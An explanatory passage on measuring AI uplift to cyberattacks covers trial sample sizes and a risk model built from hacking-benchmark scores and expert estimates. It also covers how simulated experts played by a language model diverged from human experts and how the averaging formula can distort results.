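Suppose criminals attempt a type of hacking attack 1,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. A government will tolerate at most $20 million a year in extra losses, which is ten more successes. The smallest rise that matters is therefore one percentage point, from 5% to 6%, or a factor of 1.2. By the earlier formula, a trial would need about 7,000 people in each group to show that the uplift was smaller than that.

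The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If AI led criminals to make 1,500 attempts a year, losses would rise by $50 million even if the success rate didn't change.

Murray and colleagues try to estimate all of these quantities together in SaferAI's risk model for cyberattacks. They start with an AI system's results on two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 competition challenges, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench has 40 tasks based on real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each level of ability, experts estimate every term in the researchers' version of the expected-harm sum, from the number of attackers to the damage. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of annual losses.

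In principle, a regulator could choose a maximum annual loss and use the model to find the level of ability at which expected losses would exceed it. But the step from test results to attacks is weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to real-world uplift, so they rely on expert estimates. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

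Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that human experts predicted from AI was sometimes more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. A limit based on this model could therefore change greatly depending on which experts supplied the numbers.

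The form of the estimates matters too. In two of the nine scenarios, the model implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced total risk. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. For quantities, the model calculates an average like this:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

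Suppose the number of attacks without AI is most likely ten but could be anywhere from zero to 100. The average is about 23. A simulated expert that predicts no effect from AI might again give ten as the most likely number, but with a range of five to 15, which gives an average of ten. The model's estimate would then be that AI more than halves the number of attacks, although the expert predicted no effect.

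Murray and colleagues say that controlled trials would ideally replace such guesses, but that trials are expensive, can't be run realistically with elite government hackers, and can't measure future AI models. But a trial doesn't have to supply every number. RAND's trial of novice hackers measured completion rates with and without AI, which could inform the risk model's estimates of success for similar attackers. Case records could inform its estimates of the number of attempts. The risk model could also help researchers decide what to measure next by showing which uncertain input most affects expected losses.
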